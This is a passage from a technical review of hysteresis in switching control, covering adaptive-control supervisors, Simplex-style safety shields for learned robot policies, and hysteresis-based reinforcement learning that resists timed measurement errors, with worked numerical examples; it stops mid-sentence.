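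A rule that compares the tanks can keep the thresholds apart. Let each tank's shortfall be the amount by which it is below 1 litre, or zero if it is above. The hose moves only when the other tank's shortfall is larger than the current tank's by more than a gap h, say 0.1 litres. When the hose arrives at tank 1, that tank's shortfall is 0.1 litres larger than tank 2's, and it has to be 0.1 litres smaller before the hose can leave, so the difference has to change by 0.2 litres. With the hose in tank 1, that tank gains 2 litres per minute while tank 2 loses 3, so the difference changes by at most 5 litres per minute and the hose stays for at least 0.04 minutes, or 2.4 seconds. With the hose in tank 2, the difference changes by at most 3 litres per minute, so the hose stays for at least 4 seconds.

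These minimum times rule out Zeno behaviour, but both tanks still drain. Once both are below 1 litre, the hose spends exactly 2.4 seconds in tank 1 and 4 seconds in tank 2 in each cycle. This divides the water the same way as the earlier rule that compared the two levels, so both tanks run dry close to minute 4. No choice of h can keep the tanks from running dry, because the inflow is too small.

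The repair still helps someone check the design. A check of the original model's reachable states misses the failure, but the model with the gap continues past minute 2 and reaches states in which both tanks are too low, so the same check finds it.

### Hysteresis on scores

A supervisor can also apply hysteresis to scores for its controllers instead of to the state. This method comes from adaptive control, in which engineers do not know the exact properties of the machine, so they prepare several controllers, each designed for a different model of it. While the machine runs, the supervisor scores each controller, for example by the total squared error of its model's predictions so far. A low score suggests that the model, and therefore the controller, is suitable. If the supervisor always used the controller with the lowest score, it could chatter whenever two scores were nearly equal.

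Morse, Mayne and Goodwin (1992), in *Applications of hysteresis switching in parameter adaptive control*, studied a rule from 1988 that avoids this. The supervisor keeps its current controller until that controller's score exceeds the lowest score by a fixed amount h, then switches to the controller with the lowest score. Alhajri and Safonov state in *Setting the Hysteresis Constant to Zero in Adaptive Switching Control* that the supervisor switches only finitely many times if there are finitely many controllers, no score ever falls, and at least one controller's score stays below some limit.

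When the supervisor abandons a controller, that controller's score is h above the lowest. Its score cannot fall, so the supervisor can select it again only after the lowest score has risen by at least h. But the lowest score can never exceed the limit on the best controller's score. For example, if scores start at zero or above, the limit is 2, and h is 0.5, then the supervisor can select each controller at most five times, which gives at most 15 selections with three controllers.

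Persistent noise undermines this guarantee. Morse (1995), in *Control Using Logic-Based Switching*, points out that the errors keep adding up, so even the right controller's score will almost certainly grow without limit. The usual remedy is to give old errors less and less weight, but the scores can then fall as well as rise, and the switching may never stop.

Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse (2003), in *Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems*, analyse a rule that suits such scores. It replaces the fixed difference with a ratio, so the supervisor switches when

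(1 + h) × lowest score ≤ present controller's score.

With h = 0.5, the present controller's score must be at least 50% above the lowest before the supervisor switches. Multiplying all scores by the same positive factor does not affect this comparison, even if the factor changes over time, so Hespanha and colleagues call the rule scale-independent. This makes it easier to analyse forgetting, where the weight of old errors shrinks exponentially. Multiplying every score by a matching, exponentially growing factor gives scores that never fall. The supervisor makes the same decisions with the original and rescaled scores, so a proof about the rescaled scores also covers the original ones.

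For m controllers, Hespanha and colleagues prove that the number of switches in any interval is at most

1 + m + m × log(R) / log(1 + h).

Here R is any one controller's rescaled score at the end of the interval, divided by the lowest rescaled score at the start. The rescaled scores have to change continuously, never fall, and start above some positive number. With three controllers and R = 10, there are at most 21 switches when h = 0.5 and at most 13 when h = 1. The proof resembles the one for the fixed difference, but each return to the same controller requires the lowest score to grow by a factor of 1 + h instead of by h.

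The scores have to stay above zero because a ratio provides no protection between two scores that are both almost zero. In Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, the supervisor therefore adds a small positive constant to every score. With bounded noise, the logarithm of R grows at most in proportion to time, apart from a constant. The number of switches in an interval is then at most a fixed allowance plus the length of the interval divided by

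log(1 + h) / (2λm),

where log is the natural logarithm and 2λ is the rate at which old errors lose weight. With three controllers, h = 0.5 and λ = 0.05 per second, this average interval is 1.35 seconds. A larger h or slower forgetting lengthens it.

A band on the state provides a minimum time between switches, whereas the fixed allowance in this guarantee permits bursts of rapid switches if they are rare enough. Hespanha and Morse prove that this guarantee is sufficient for stability when the supervisor switches among stable linear systems and the average interval between switches is long enough. In their adaptive control system, all signals stay bounded for any bounded noise and disturbance if λ/log(1 + h) is small enough.

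Alhajri and Safonov note that score hysteresis with a positive h also slows the supervisor's response and lets it keep a controller whose score is up to h worse than the best. They prove that h can safely be zero if the controllers form a continuous range and the score rises by a definite amount with distance from the best one. The choice of controller then settles instead of jumping between distant alternatives. This result does not help a supervisor with only a task policy and a fallback. With two controllers, the condition would require the better one to lead by a fixed margin at all times from some point on, so if the scores vary continuously, the same controller would stay better from then on. Morse observes that the time a real supervisor needs to compare the scores also reduces the need for hysteresis, because it prevents infinitely fast switching.

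The theorem that switching stops applies to a supervisor that scores past errors, because those errors are evidence about which model fits the machine, and that does not change. The theorem does not carry over to a supervisor that scores present danger, since danger falls whenever the fallback moves the robot away from the wall. With any fixed band that both controllers can cross, a robot near the wall keeps switching forever.

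A hysteresis band that narrows near the target is useful when the state has to settle there, because a fixed band can leave it swinging back and forth. The TU Delft lecture slides *Modeling & Control of Hybrid Systems* give such a rule for switching between linear systems that have a stable weighted average. These systems have a Lyapunov function that, in every state, at least one mode reduces at a guaranteed rate. The supervisor selects such a mode and keeps it until the rate of decrease drops to half the guaranteed rate. Near the target, both the gap between these two rates and the speed of the state are small, so the time in each mode still has a positive minimum while the state converges to the target.

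### Joining a local and a global controller

Switching can also end when both controllers lead to the same target. Sanfelice considers a local controller, which performs well but works only near the target, and a global controller, which performs less well but can bring the system there from anywhere. The supervisor uses two sets around the target, one inside the other. The global controller runs until the state enters the inner set. The local controller then runs unless the state leaves the outer set.

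This works only if, from any starting state in the inner set, the local controller keeps the state away from the outer set's edge and makes it converge to the target. In an exact model, the local controller then keeps control permanently once the global controller hands over. The robot near the wall does not meet this condition, because its task policy always takes it from the return threshold to the takeover threshold.

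The distance between the two sets also determines how much noise the supervisor can tolerate. Suppose the inner set has a radius of 1 metre, and the local controller may let the distance from the target double before reducing it. The outer set then needs a radius of more than 2 metres. If it is 2.5 metres, measurement errors of up to about 16 centimetres cannot cause a return to the global controller, provided they affect only the supervisor. With a 16-centimetre error, the true distance at the handover is at most 1.16 metres, it can double to at most 2.32 metres, and the largest reading is 2.48 metres.

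Sanfelice tested this approach in simulation on a pendulum on a cart. One controller starts the pendulum moving from its lowest position, a second pumps energy into the swing, and a third balances the pendulum upright. The balancing controller takes over when half the sum of the squared angle and squared angular velocity falls to 0.1, and gives up control if this quantity exceeds 0.23. With normally distributed noise of variance 0.1 on each measurement, the balancing controller took over and kept control. With ten times as much noise, the quantity sometimes exceeded 0.23, and the supervisor then switched rapidly between the energy-pumping and balancing controllers before the pendulum was balanced again.

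The same simulations tested how often the supervisor and controllers had to update. The pendulum reached the upright position in a single swing with update intervals of up to about 0.6 seconds. Longer intervals required more swings, and beyond about 0.85 seconds failures became more common. Sanfelice notes that commercial devices typically update every few milliseconds, which is far more often than this system needed.

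The loss of performance from such a band can be very small. In *Quasi-Optimal Robust Stabilization of Control Systems*, Prieur and Trélat study controllers that reach a target in the shortest possible time but can change abruptly at certain surfaces, where small measurement errors could cause trouble. Near these surfaces, they use other controllers to move the state quickly away, with hysteresis between them and the time-optimal controller. They prove that, for any extra time a designer allows, however short, such a combination can reach the target within the shortest possible time plus that extra time, from anywhere in a chosen bounded region. It also tolerates small measurement errors, actuator errors and disturbances. The result applies to a class of systems that stand still when the control is zero, excluding those with certain degenerate time-optimal paths. How much noise the combination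 tolerates may depend on the extra time allowed, and the theorem guarantees only that this amount is positive away from the target.

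## When do safety shields around learned policies chatter, and what rules return control to the policy?

A shield chatters when the task policy keeps driving the system toward the edge of the recoverable set and the shield checks at every step whether the policy may continue. After one fallback step, the check passes again and the task policy drives the system back to the edge. Requiring the system to be further inside the set before the task policy resumes slows this cycle. Many supervisors for learned policies have a separate rule for returning control, but some of these rules guarantee only one control period under the task policy before the fallback can take over again.

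### The one-step check

Model predictive shielding lets the task policy control the next step only if a simulation shows that the fallback could still recover afterwards. Otherwise the fallback controls that step, and the supervisor repeats the test from the new state.

Suppose the robot near the wall uses this test with steps of 0.1 seconds, and the edge of the recoverable set is at x = 0. In each step, either the task policy moves the robot 0.1 metres towards the wall or the fallback moves it 0.2 metres away. From x = −0.25, one step of the task policy leads to −0.15, where the fallback could still recover, so the test passes. The next step leads to −0.05 and also passes. Another would lead to +0.05, outside the set, so the fallback takes over and moves the robot back to −0.25. The cycle repeats every 0.3 seconds, so control switches 400 times a minute, and the fallback drives for one step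 in three.

In effect, this shield has a single threshold at x = −0.1. The test passes at or below that position and fails above it, whichever controller is in control.

With the return threshold from the earlier example (x = −0.6) added, the fallback takes three steps to move the robot from −0.05 past the threshold to −0.65. The task policy then takes six steps to bring it back to −0.05. The cycle lasts 0.9 seconds, which gives 133 switches a minute, and the fallback still drives for a third of the time.

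If the simulation is exact, the robot is safe with or without the return threshold. The threshold matters when there are random disturbances, because it reduces how often the robot comes within 5 centimetres of the edge from 200 times a minute to 67. If a gust could push the robot over the edge only from its closest position, gusts would have about a third as many chances to do so.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how the risks a shield allows at each step can add up. One action has a 10% chance of leading to a bad state, a safe alternative is always available, and the total risk over four steps must not exceed 10%. A shield that considers each step separately can allow the risky action every time, because the policy could still choose the safe one at every later step. A policy that takes the risky action all four times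 has a 34% chance of reaching a bad state.

Variation in the policy's commands can also cause switching. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose a Simplex switch for vehicles and drones that use large general-purpose neural networks, whose behaviour they describe as stochastic. Suppose such a network commands a random speed between 0.5 and 1.5 metres per second towards the wall. At x = −0.1, the one-step test passes about half the time. The return threshold at −0.6 prevents the resulting switching because the fallback keeps control wherever the test's outcome depends on chance.

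### Why standard shields have no return threshold

Könighofer and colleagues list permissiveness among the characteristics of a shield. A permissive shield never blocks a safe action. A shield with a return threshold is not permissive, because while the fallback brings the robot from −0.25 to −0.6, the shield overrides commands that would pass the one-step test.

A return threshold also complicates training. According to Könighofer and colleagues, learning algorithms that converge without a shield also converge with one, as long as the shield's corrections stay fixed. With two thresholds, the correction at a given position depends on which controller is active. To keep the convergence guarantee, the designer would have to include the active controller in the state the learning algorithm observes.

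In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) study systems with finitely many states, where each step earns a reward that depends on the state and the choice of controller. They prove that if any safe switching rule exists, some optimal safe rule chooses the controller from the current state alone, which seems to make memory in the switching rule unnecessary.

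But this reward does not penalize switching. Suppose each step of the task policy near the wall earns one point, and later points count slightly less, as in their model. In the nine steps from a takeover, the one-step check gives the task policy steps 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9, while the version with a return threshold gives it steps 4 to 9. Both earn six points before discounting, but the one-step check earns them earlier, so it scores higher even though it chatters, switching six times instead of twice. If each switch lost enough points, the version with the return threshold would score higher, and the best choice at a given position would depend on which controller was already driving.

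Miller and colleagues also measured the share of time the supervisor used the task policy, not how often it switched. In one aircraft simulation, a learned supervisor used the task policy 89% of the time, compared with 65% for a supervisor that calculated which states the aircraft could reach.

### Does a longer certified stretch reduce switching?

Gatekeeper, a related method, tests many durations for running the task policy instead of one step. It starts with the longest, for example 6 seconds, and works down until it finds one after which the fallback could still recover. The task policy may then run for that long. The fallback takes over only if no duration passes the test.

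Kim and colleagues compare such methods by their inactive sets, the states where each method leaves the task policy's command unchanged. They prove that gatekeeper's inactive set contains that of model predictive shielding, as long as gatekeeper's search includes a duration of one step. A third method, the backup control barrier function, adjusts the command instead of switching controllers. They also prove that gatekeeper's inactive set contains the interior of this method's inactive set, relative to the recoverable set. The result leaves out the edge because the task policy may immediately leave the third method's inactive set from there.

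Gatekeeper accepts more states because a recovery that is impossible now may become possible later. In one of the paper's simulations, a vehicle passes a round obstacle, and the task policy steers to one side while the fallback steers to the other. When the vehicle is close to the obstacle, switching to the fallback immediately could cause a collision, but the vehicle can continue past the obstacle and change sides afterwards. This makes the method more dependent on its predictions, since the vehicle may have no immediate recovery if something unexpected happens on the way.

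In the wall example, gatekeeper still produces the same 0.3-second cycle. From x = −0.25, the longest duration that passes is two steps, so the task policy drives for two steps. No duration passes at −0.05, so the fallback drives for one step. A larger recoverable set would not help either. If its edge were a metre closer to the wall, the robot would reach it a second later and then chatter at the same rate, because the rate depends on the two speeds and the length of a step.

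A larger inactive set reduces switching if the task policy's path no longer reaches the set's edge, as in the highway simulation by Kim and colleagues. The car's own lane was clear, another vehicle was moving in the adjacent lane, and the fallback was to change to an empty lane further over. Model predictive shielding made this lane change unnecessarily and used the task policy only 67.5% of the time, while Gatekeeper used it 100% of the time and never switched.

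In the other driving task, a robot had to get through a narrow hallway while an obstacle just as wide repeatedly passed through it. With model predictive shielding, the robot retreated to a side pocket each time and never reached its goal, whereas with gatekeeper it retreated once and then went on to the goal. Averaged over five trials, the task policy drove 55.3% of the time with model predictive shielding and 87.5% with gatekeeper.

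These percentages do not show how often control switched. With steps of 0.1 seconds, a fallback share of 44.7% could come from one long period of fallback control or from isolated single steps, which would mean almost nine switches a second. Kim and colleagues also report that model predictive shielding certified 0.06 seconds on average. This adds no information, because each test certifies either 0.1 seconds or nothing, so the average is just 0.1 seconds times the task policy's share.

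A larger inactive set can cause switching. A fallback that brings the robot to rest at x = −0.4 keeps control permanently if the return threshold is −0.6. If the designer enlarges the return region to include −0.4, the task policy regains control and repeated switching begins.

### The delivery robot's return rule

The supervisor that Jäger and colleagues built for their delivery robot in 2026 uses a Lyapunov function V to decide when to return control. V depends on the robot's distance from the path and its heading error, and is zero when both are zero. The fallback provably converges from any state where V is at most a certain level c. These states form an ellipse, and the supervisor returns control when

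V ≤ αc, with α between 0 and 1.

Jäger and colleagues chose the Simplex architecture over safety filters partly because such filters chatter. Their own switch also has a hysteresis band, and they include α, which they call the hysteresis ratio, to prevent chattering at the boundary.

To find the width that α adds to the band, we have to convert it into a distance. V grows with the square of the distance from the centre, so the ellipse for αc is smaller than the ellipse for c by a factor of √α in every direction. The gap between the two edges is therefore at least

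(1 − √α) × the smallest semi-axis,

where the smallest semi-axis is the shortest distance from the centre to the edge of the larger ellipse. The gap is 10.6% of this distance for α = 0.8 and 5.1% for α = 0.9. If the distance were 0.4 metres, the gaps would be 4.2 and 2.1 centimetres. (One error is in metres and the other in radians, so a designer first has to put them on a common scale.) A robot that moves away from the path at 1 metre per second covers 5 centimetres in one 50-millisecond control period, so gaps of this size would offer little protection by themselves.

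Most of the protection has to come from the takeover rule. The team found the region this rule uses by calculating the fallback's future paths for different path curvatures. That region is larger than the ellipse, so a gap remains between them even when α is 1.

The forecast in the takeover rule can reduce this gap, because the supervisor checks where the task policy's command would lead after several control periods. With a forecast of ten periods, or 0.5 seconds, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 0.75 metres, so a bad command could trigger a takeover while the robot is still inside the ellipse. But the return rule checks only the state, not the command the task policy would give next, so a policy that keeps giving bad commands could regain control, drive for one period and lose control again.

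Jäger and colleagues argue that the supervisor needs no minimum time between switches because V is a common Lyapunov function inside the ellipse, which makes the system stable however often control switches. This requires every controller to reduce V. They proved that the fallback does, but there is no such proof for an unverified neural network, so the robot's safety depends on the takeover check.

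The team tested α values of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 in Gazebo, a robot simulator. The robot drove a circular path while they injected faults into the task policy. With a ten-period forecast and the faster of two fallbacks, the largest deviations from the path in ten runs were 0.774, 0.670 and 0.812 metres respectively. With the slower fallback, they were 0.703, 0.681 and 0.689 metres. The team concluded that α had no systematic effect on tracking. But they compared deviations, not numbers of switches, so the test does not show whether α reduces chattering. They propose further work on whether this hysteresis is necessary, since the large takeover region may be enough.

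The same work also reports recovery times, which give some indication of the switching rate. In 4,000 simulated runs with the same equations as the safety proof, the mean was between 2.3 and 2.8 seconds, depending on the fallback, and the shortest recovery lasted 0.45 seconds, or nine control periods. The fallback therefore never alternated with the task policy at every step in these runs.

On the physical robot, control switched repeatedly, but far more slowly than in chattering. The team injected 5 to 10 faults in each test. On the widest circle, with a ten-period forecast, the fallback took over 25 to 28 times per test, or at least 2.5 times per fault. The other tests had 1 to 14 takeovers. In the single-fallback tests with the most takeovers, interventions lasted 3.1 to 3.8 seconds on average.

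A band on the state cannot prevent switches caused by a moving takeover threshold. The takeover region depends on the supervisor's estimate of the path's curvature, and that dependence caused the isolated single-period false alarm described earlier. Control returned at the next check, so the robot must already have been inside the return ellipse. To reduce false alarms, the team estimated curvature from 61 waypoints on the physical robot instead of the 11 in the idealised simulation, although this can underestimate sharp bends.

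The supervisor can also switch between fallbacks during a recovery, but only to one with a shorter maximum recovery time. With two fallbacks, it can switch at most once per recovery. These switches cannot chatter, because the supervisor cannot return to the slower fallback until the task policy has regained control.

### Return rules in other Simplex supervisors

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes a programming framework for robots with a supervisor that runs at fixed intervals. The supervisor switches to the fallback if any commands could take the robot out of the safe set within two intervals. It returns control to the policy when the robot is in a "safer" set, from which no commands could take it out of the safe set within two intervals. According to Desai and colleagues, this condition prevents an immediate switch back to the fallback. But it guarantees the policy only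 one interval of control, because the robot may fail the two-interval test at the next check.

For their drone's flight controller, Desai and colleagues chose the largest safer set that the condition allows. This set contains every safe state in which the takeover rule does not apply, so there is no band between the two thresholds. In the wall example, with periods of 0.1 seconds and a top speed of 1 metre per second towards the wall, both thresholds would be at x = −0.2. The robot would cycle through −0.35, −0.25 and −0.15 in 0.3 seconds, just as it does with the one-step check but 10 centimetres further from the wall. Desai and colleagues note that a larger safer set increases the use of the task policy but may also increase switching, and they leave the choice to the programmer.

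The same drone's battery supervisor has a wide hysteresis band. It lands the drone when the remaining charge might soon be too low for a safe landing, and returns control only when the charge is above 85%.

Desai and colleagues also found that the fallback took over 109 times in 104 hours of simulated flight, and that the task policy was in control more than 96% of the time. The drone did not chatter much on average, even though its flight controller had no hysteresis band. This was probably because the task policy rarely flew it close to the takeover threshold. The drone crashed 34 times, and each time the supervisor had ordered the switch but the computer did not run the fallback in time. Every takeover carries this risk, so chattering would make crashes more likely.

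Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, use two return rules with more generous margins. For a simulated artificial pancreas, which controls a patient's insulin, the supervisor simulates the task policy and returns control if no takeover would occur within ten time steps. For a small rover among obstacles, it returns control when the nearest obstacle is at least

m × (top speed) × (time step) + (margin for a safe stop from top speed)

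away. With m = 5, a top speed of 0.8 metres per second, a step of 0.1 seconds and a stopping margin of 0.41 metres, the return threshold is 0.81 metres. At top speed, the takeover threshold is 0.41 metres, so the band is 0.4 metres wide. At lower speeds it is wider, because the rover needs less room to stop. After each return, the task policy keeps control for at least four steps, or 0.4 seconds.

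Phan and colleagues state that these rules avoid excessive switching and that the exact margin made little difference. Their figures for the rover do not show the switching rate. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs and drove for a total of 70,974 steps. This averages about 16 seconds in each of those 456 runs, but that time could be one intervention or many.

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, supervise a neural network that controls voltage in a small power grid. They use a barrier certificate h, a function of the state that is negative in unsafe states and provides a proof that the fallback keeps the system safe. The fallback takes over if h might fall to zero within the next control period. To prevent frequent switching, the supervisor returns control only when

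h ≥ m × (control period) × |rate of change of h|, with m above 1.

At its present rate of change, h would then take at least m periods to reach zero. The state must also be far enough inside the grid's operating limits to stay within them for m periods.

Damare and colleagues call the rule a heuristic, and the wall example shows why it doesn't guarantee m periods before the task policy reaches the edge. Let h be the distance to the edge, with m = 5 and a period of 0.1 seconds. If the supervisor calculates the rate of change under the active fallback, a fallback that retreats at 2 metres per second returns control at a distance of 1 metre. The task policy then needs ten periods to reach the edge. A gentler fallback that retreats at 0.5 metres per second returns control at 0.25 metres, which the task policy covers in two and a half periods instead of five. If the fallback stops the robot just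 inside the edge, the rate of change is zero and the rule is satisfied immediately. Damare and colleagues mention a stricter rule that guarantees m periods by using the highest possible rate of change, but it might leave the fallback in control for longer than necessary.

The table compares the return rules by the shortest time the task policy can have control before the next takeover.

| Supervisor | Control returns when | Shortest time under the task policy |
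|---|---|---|
| Model predictive shielding | the fallback could still recover after one more step | one step |
| Delivery robot | V is at most αc | one period |
| SOTER | no commands could leave the safe set within two periods | one period |
| Neural Simplex, rover | the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away | four steps |
| Neural Simplex, pancreas | a simulation shows no takeover within ten steps | ten steps, if the simulation is exact |
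| Barrier-certificate Simplex | h is at least m periods from zero at its present rate | usually m periods, but not guaranteed |

### Training a policy to stay away from the edge

All these rules determine only how soon the task policy returns to the takeover threshold. Whether it returns at all depends partly on how engineers trained it.

Phan and colleagues compared two ways of training a neural network to balance a pendulum. In the first, whenever the network gave a command from which the fallback could not have recovered, the fallback's command replaced it, and the network learned from the replacement. In the second, the network received a large penalty for each such command, and the fallback then ended the run safely. After a million training steps, the team tested the networks from 1,000 starting states. The networks trained with replacements gave an unrecoverable command in every run,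 after about 15 steps on average, while those trained with penalties gave none in runs of 500 steps. The results were the same for two learning algorithms.

Because of the replacements, the network never received a low reward for an unrecoverable command, which is probably why it did not learn to avoid them. Each test run ended at the first such command, so the experiment does not measure chattering. But a network that gives an unrecoverable command in every run would repeatedly trigger a shield. Könighofer and colleagues also suggest that a shield can add negative rewards for risky actions during training, so that the policy learns to avoid them.

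In Phan and colleagues' system, this training continues during operation. While the fallback is in control, the system simulates what the task policy would have done and retrains it with the same penalties. For the rover, the initial network triggered the takeover condition in 100 of 1,000 test runs. After about 71,000 updates, it did so in 8 and reached its target in 970, up from 865. For the artificial pancreas, which began with a deliberately undertrained network, takeovers occurred in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the following 9,600.

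Retraining of this kind can remove the cause of chattering, because a task policy that no longer pushes the state over the threshold doesn't trigger the fallback there. But the network improves only through takeovers, so the supervisor still needs a return rule that works while the network is learning.

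## Can hysteresis protect a choice among learned policies from noise and attack?

Hysteresis can protect a choice among learned policies as long as observation errors stay below half the width of the hysteresis band. In simulations, vehicles using hysteresis got past obstacles where those using policies without memory stalled or crashed. A supervisor can also hold each choice for a time calculated from a forecast, so designers don't need to know in advance where the choice is sensitive to errors. But errors timed to match these holds can still keep a system from reaching its target, and the developers of these methods tested them only in simulation.

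### Decision points

The switching surface discussed so far separates a task policy from a fallback. A learned policy can also have its own switching surface, where it changes from one way of doing the task to another.

Suppose a vehicle drives towards an obstacle at a constant 1 metre per second, with its target directly behind the obstacle. A policy without memory, which steers using only the current observation, steers left when the vehicle is well to the left of the line through the obstacle and the target, and right when it is well to the right. The command therefore has to change somewhere in between. If it changes abruptly, two almost identical observations lead to opposite commands. If it changes smoothly, as the output of a neural network usually does, some observation in between leads to no steering, and the vehicle drives into the obstacle.

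De Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022), in *Hysteresis-Based RL*, call the states where this happens critical points. These decision points form a repelling surface like those described earlier, so a vehicle with exact observations soon moves away from them.

Well-timed measurement errors can stop a policy from steering a vehicle around an obstacle. Suppose the policy steers left or right at 1 metre per second and decides every 0.05 seconds, and the measured position can be wrong by up to 10 centimetres. Errors that alternate at every decision can then make the vehicle zigzag within 2.5 centimetres of the line where the policy switches between left and right, until it hits the obstacle. Smaller errors can do the same to a policy that decides more often.

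Random errors rarely hold the vehicle near the line for long. If each error is independent and equally likely to take any value up to 10 centimetres either way, a vehicle that starts on the line takes 0.13 seconds on average to get 10 centimetres away. At that distance, no error can reverse the choice. The main danger is therefore an attacker who can time the errors, or a disturbance that happens to alternate at the rate that keeps the vehicle near the line.

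A common defence is to train the policy under attack or make it plan for the worst case. In *MultiHyRL*, De Priester, Bell and colleagues (2024) argue that this cannot solve the problem, because the resulting policy still has no memory. Training can move the decision point but not remove it. Hand-designed controllers have the same problem. According to *Hybrid Set-Seeking Systems* (2025), several standard obstacle-avoidance methods can leave a vehicle deadlocked, and no smooth rule without memory can robustly steer it round an obstacle to a target. *A Safe Hybrid Control Framework for Car-like Robot with Guaranteed Global Path-Invariance* (2025) uses hysteresis to keep a car-like robot on a path, because arbitrarily small noise can defeat an abrupt switch without memory.

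### Adding one bit of memory

The 2022 method, called HyRL, turns one learned policy into two and stores which of them is in control. Its developers illustrate it with a point that moves round a circle in either direction and should stop at angle 0. At angle π, on the opposite side, both directions are equally good. The method has five main stages:

1. Train a policy in the usual way. On the circle, the learning algorithm PPO found a policy that moves clockwise from the upper half and anticlockwise from the lower half.
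2. Find the critical points, where neighbouring starting states lead in opposite directions. Here, the only one is at π.
3. Divide the states into two regions at the critical points, then extend each region across the divide. To find the extension, HyRL runs each region's motion backwards in time, in this case for 0.5 seconds. The regions become 0 to 1.13π and 0.87π to 2π.
4. Train a new policy for each region, starting from the original one. One learns only to move clockwise and the other only anticlockwise, so neither has to learn an abrupt change.
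5. Switch policies only when the state leaves the region of the policy in control.

The regions overlap by 0.26π (about 0.82 radians), and this overlap is the hysteresis band. In a simulation with errors of 0.1 radians, the original policy stayed stuck near π. HyRL reached the target from the same start with the same errors, whichever of its two policies started in control.

De Priester and colleagues also tested a vehicle that moves forward at speed 1 and chooses among five sideways speeds. They trained its original policy with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action and picks the one with the highest estimate. With position errors of 0.1, this policy got past the obstacle from starting points 0.15 to either side of the centre line, but crashed from the centre. HyRL got past it from all five starting points they tried.

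The overlap, like any hysteresis band, has to be more than twice as wide as the largest error. The team states only that it has to be wider than the largest error. The circle example easily meets the stricter condition. For the obstacle, they showed only that the overlap was at least 0.11 wide, which does not guarantee protection against errors of 0.1.

### Many obstacles and deliberate attacks

MultiHyRL extends the method to any number of obstacles. Its simulated vehicle controls its speed and rate of turn. It observes the distance and direction to the target, and an overhead image of its surroundings that covers a square 2 units wide.

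The team trained the policies with a single obstacle. To find the critical points, they started with a grid of states and simulated the vehicle from pairs of starting points on opposite sides of each state. If the two paths diverged by more than a threshold, the team kept that state and repeated the search with closer pairs. They then built two overlapping regions, one for passing on each side, and trained a policy for each. The supervisor rotates and scales these regions to fit other obstacles without further training.

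The supervisor stores which side to pass on and which obstacle the vehicle is currently avoiding. Without a record of the current obstacle, a vehicle halfway between two obstacles could keep switching which one it avoids. The areas assigned to neighbouring obstacles therefore overlap too.

De Priester and colleagues compared MultiHyRL with an ordinary PPO policy in tests with eight and ten obstacles. Their attack shifted the vehicle's measured position by 0.2 in each coordinate, its measured heading by 0.3 radians, or both by smaller amounts, and reversed the error at every control step. Under attack, the PPO policy got stuck in front of obstacles from many starting points. It also got stuck from a few without an attack, because its steering command changes smoothly and is zero somewhere in front of each obstacle. MultiHyRL reached the target from every starting point in every test. Without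 an attack, its paths were typically slightly longer than the PPO policy's.

Further simulations used obstacles of different sizes and moving obstacles. With position errors of 0.2, the PPO policy hit some of the moving obstacles and MultiHyRL hit none. The two also played a simplified game of Capture the Flag under the same errors, and MultiHyRL was ahead 6–1 in the last published frame.

These tests favour MultiHyRL because they use an error that reverses at every step, which is close to the worst attack on a policy without memory but has little effect on a supervisor that ignores small changes. A harder test would search for the errors that do most damage to MultiHyRL itself. For example, a constant error could make the vehicle pass too close to an obstacle, and hysteresis would not help because it protects the choice of side but not the accuracy of the path. The attack also left the image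 consistent with the false position, and the team did not test attacks that alter the image directly.

The main tests also kept the obstacles more than 2.8 units apart, so that the vehicle never saw two at once. The two policies might not be enough in a crowded space, since each learned to avoid only one obstacle at a time. The heading has its own decision point, because a vehicle facing directly away from its target can turn either way. The team notes that this point would need the same treatment as the circle.

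### Holding a choice for a forecast time

Both methods require someone to find the decision points first. In *A Timer-Based Hybrid Supervisor for Robust, Chatter-Free Policy Switching*, de Priester and Sanfelice (2025) avoid this step with a supervisor that chooses among several learned policies. Each policy has a value function, which predicts the total future reward from any state under that policy, with later rewards counting less.

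The simplest rule is always to use the policy with the highest value. But where two values are equal, small errors can reverse the choice. The score-based hysteresis described earlier would require a margin before each switch. The new supervisor uses the margin to calculate a holding time instead:

1. Choose the policy with the highest value at the measured state.
2. Use a model of the system to forecast its motion under this policy, up to a maximum holding time.
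3. Find the first moment in the forecast when another policy's value would be better by at least a fraction μ.
4. Hold the chosen policy until that moment, or for the maximum time if there is no such moment.
5. After that, switch as soon as another policy has the highest value, and start again.

In the third step, "better by a fraction μ" means that

(other policy's value − chosen policy's value) / |chosen policy's value| ≥ μ.

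The absolute value makes the comparison work when values are negative. A very small constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero.

The first test uses a point on a line that should settle at either −1 or 1. One policy moves it towards −1 and the other towards 1, each at a speed equal to the point's distance from that target. At every moment, the point loses reward in proportion to its distance from the nearer target. Near the middle, the simplest rule is therefore to move towards the nearer target, which means switching policies at 0.

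Further out, at −3, the rule picks the policy for the target at 1, because this policy moves the point at speed 4 and the other only at speed 2. The other policy becomes the better choice at about −1.6. With μ = 0.1 and a maximum hold of 0.5 seconds, an exact calculation from −3 shows that the other policy will be 10% better after about 0.45 seconds, so the supervisor would hold its first choice for that long instead of the full 0.5 seconds.

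De Priester and Sanfelice added an error of 0.3 that changed sign every 0.05 seconds. Under the simplest rule, a point that started near 0 chattered there and never reached a target. With the new supervisor, the point reached a target from every start they tried.

An attacker who knows the holding time could still trap the point. Suppose the point is at −0.245 and the supervisor has just chosen the target at 1. After 0.5 seconds, the point reaches 0.245. An error of −0.3 gives a reading of −0.055, so the supervisor switches to the other policy, which takes the point back to −0.245 in another 0.5 seconds. An error of +0.3 then makes the supervisor switch back, and the cycle repeats. Two switches a second is hardly chattering, but the point never reaches a target. Holding each choice for 0.62 seconds would prevent this, because the point would then move from −0.3 to 0.3 during one hold.

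### How long to hold

The developers' guideline for the maximum hold can give a much shorter time. It requires more than

(largest error) / (greatest speed).

The greatest speed between −3 and 3 is 4, so the guideline gives 0.3/4 = 0.075 seconds. But the point moves at only about 1 near the decision point, so in that time it covers about 0.07, less than a quarter of the error. The greatest speed is the wrong one to use, because the hold has to be long enough where the system moves slowly. A safer rule is

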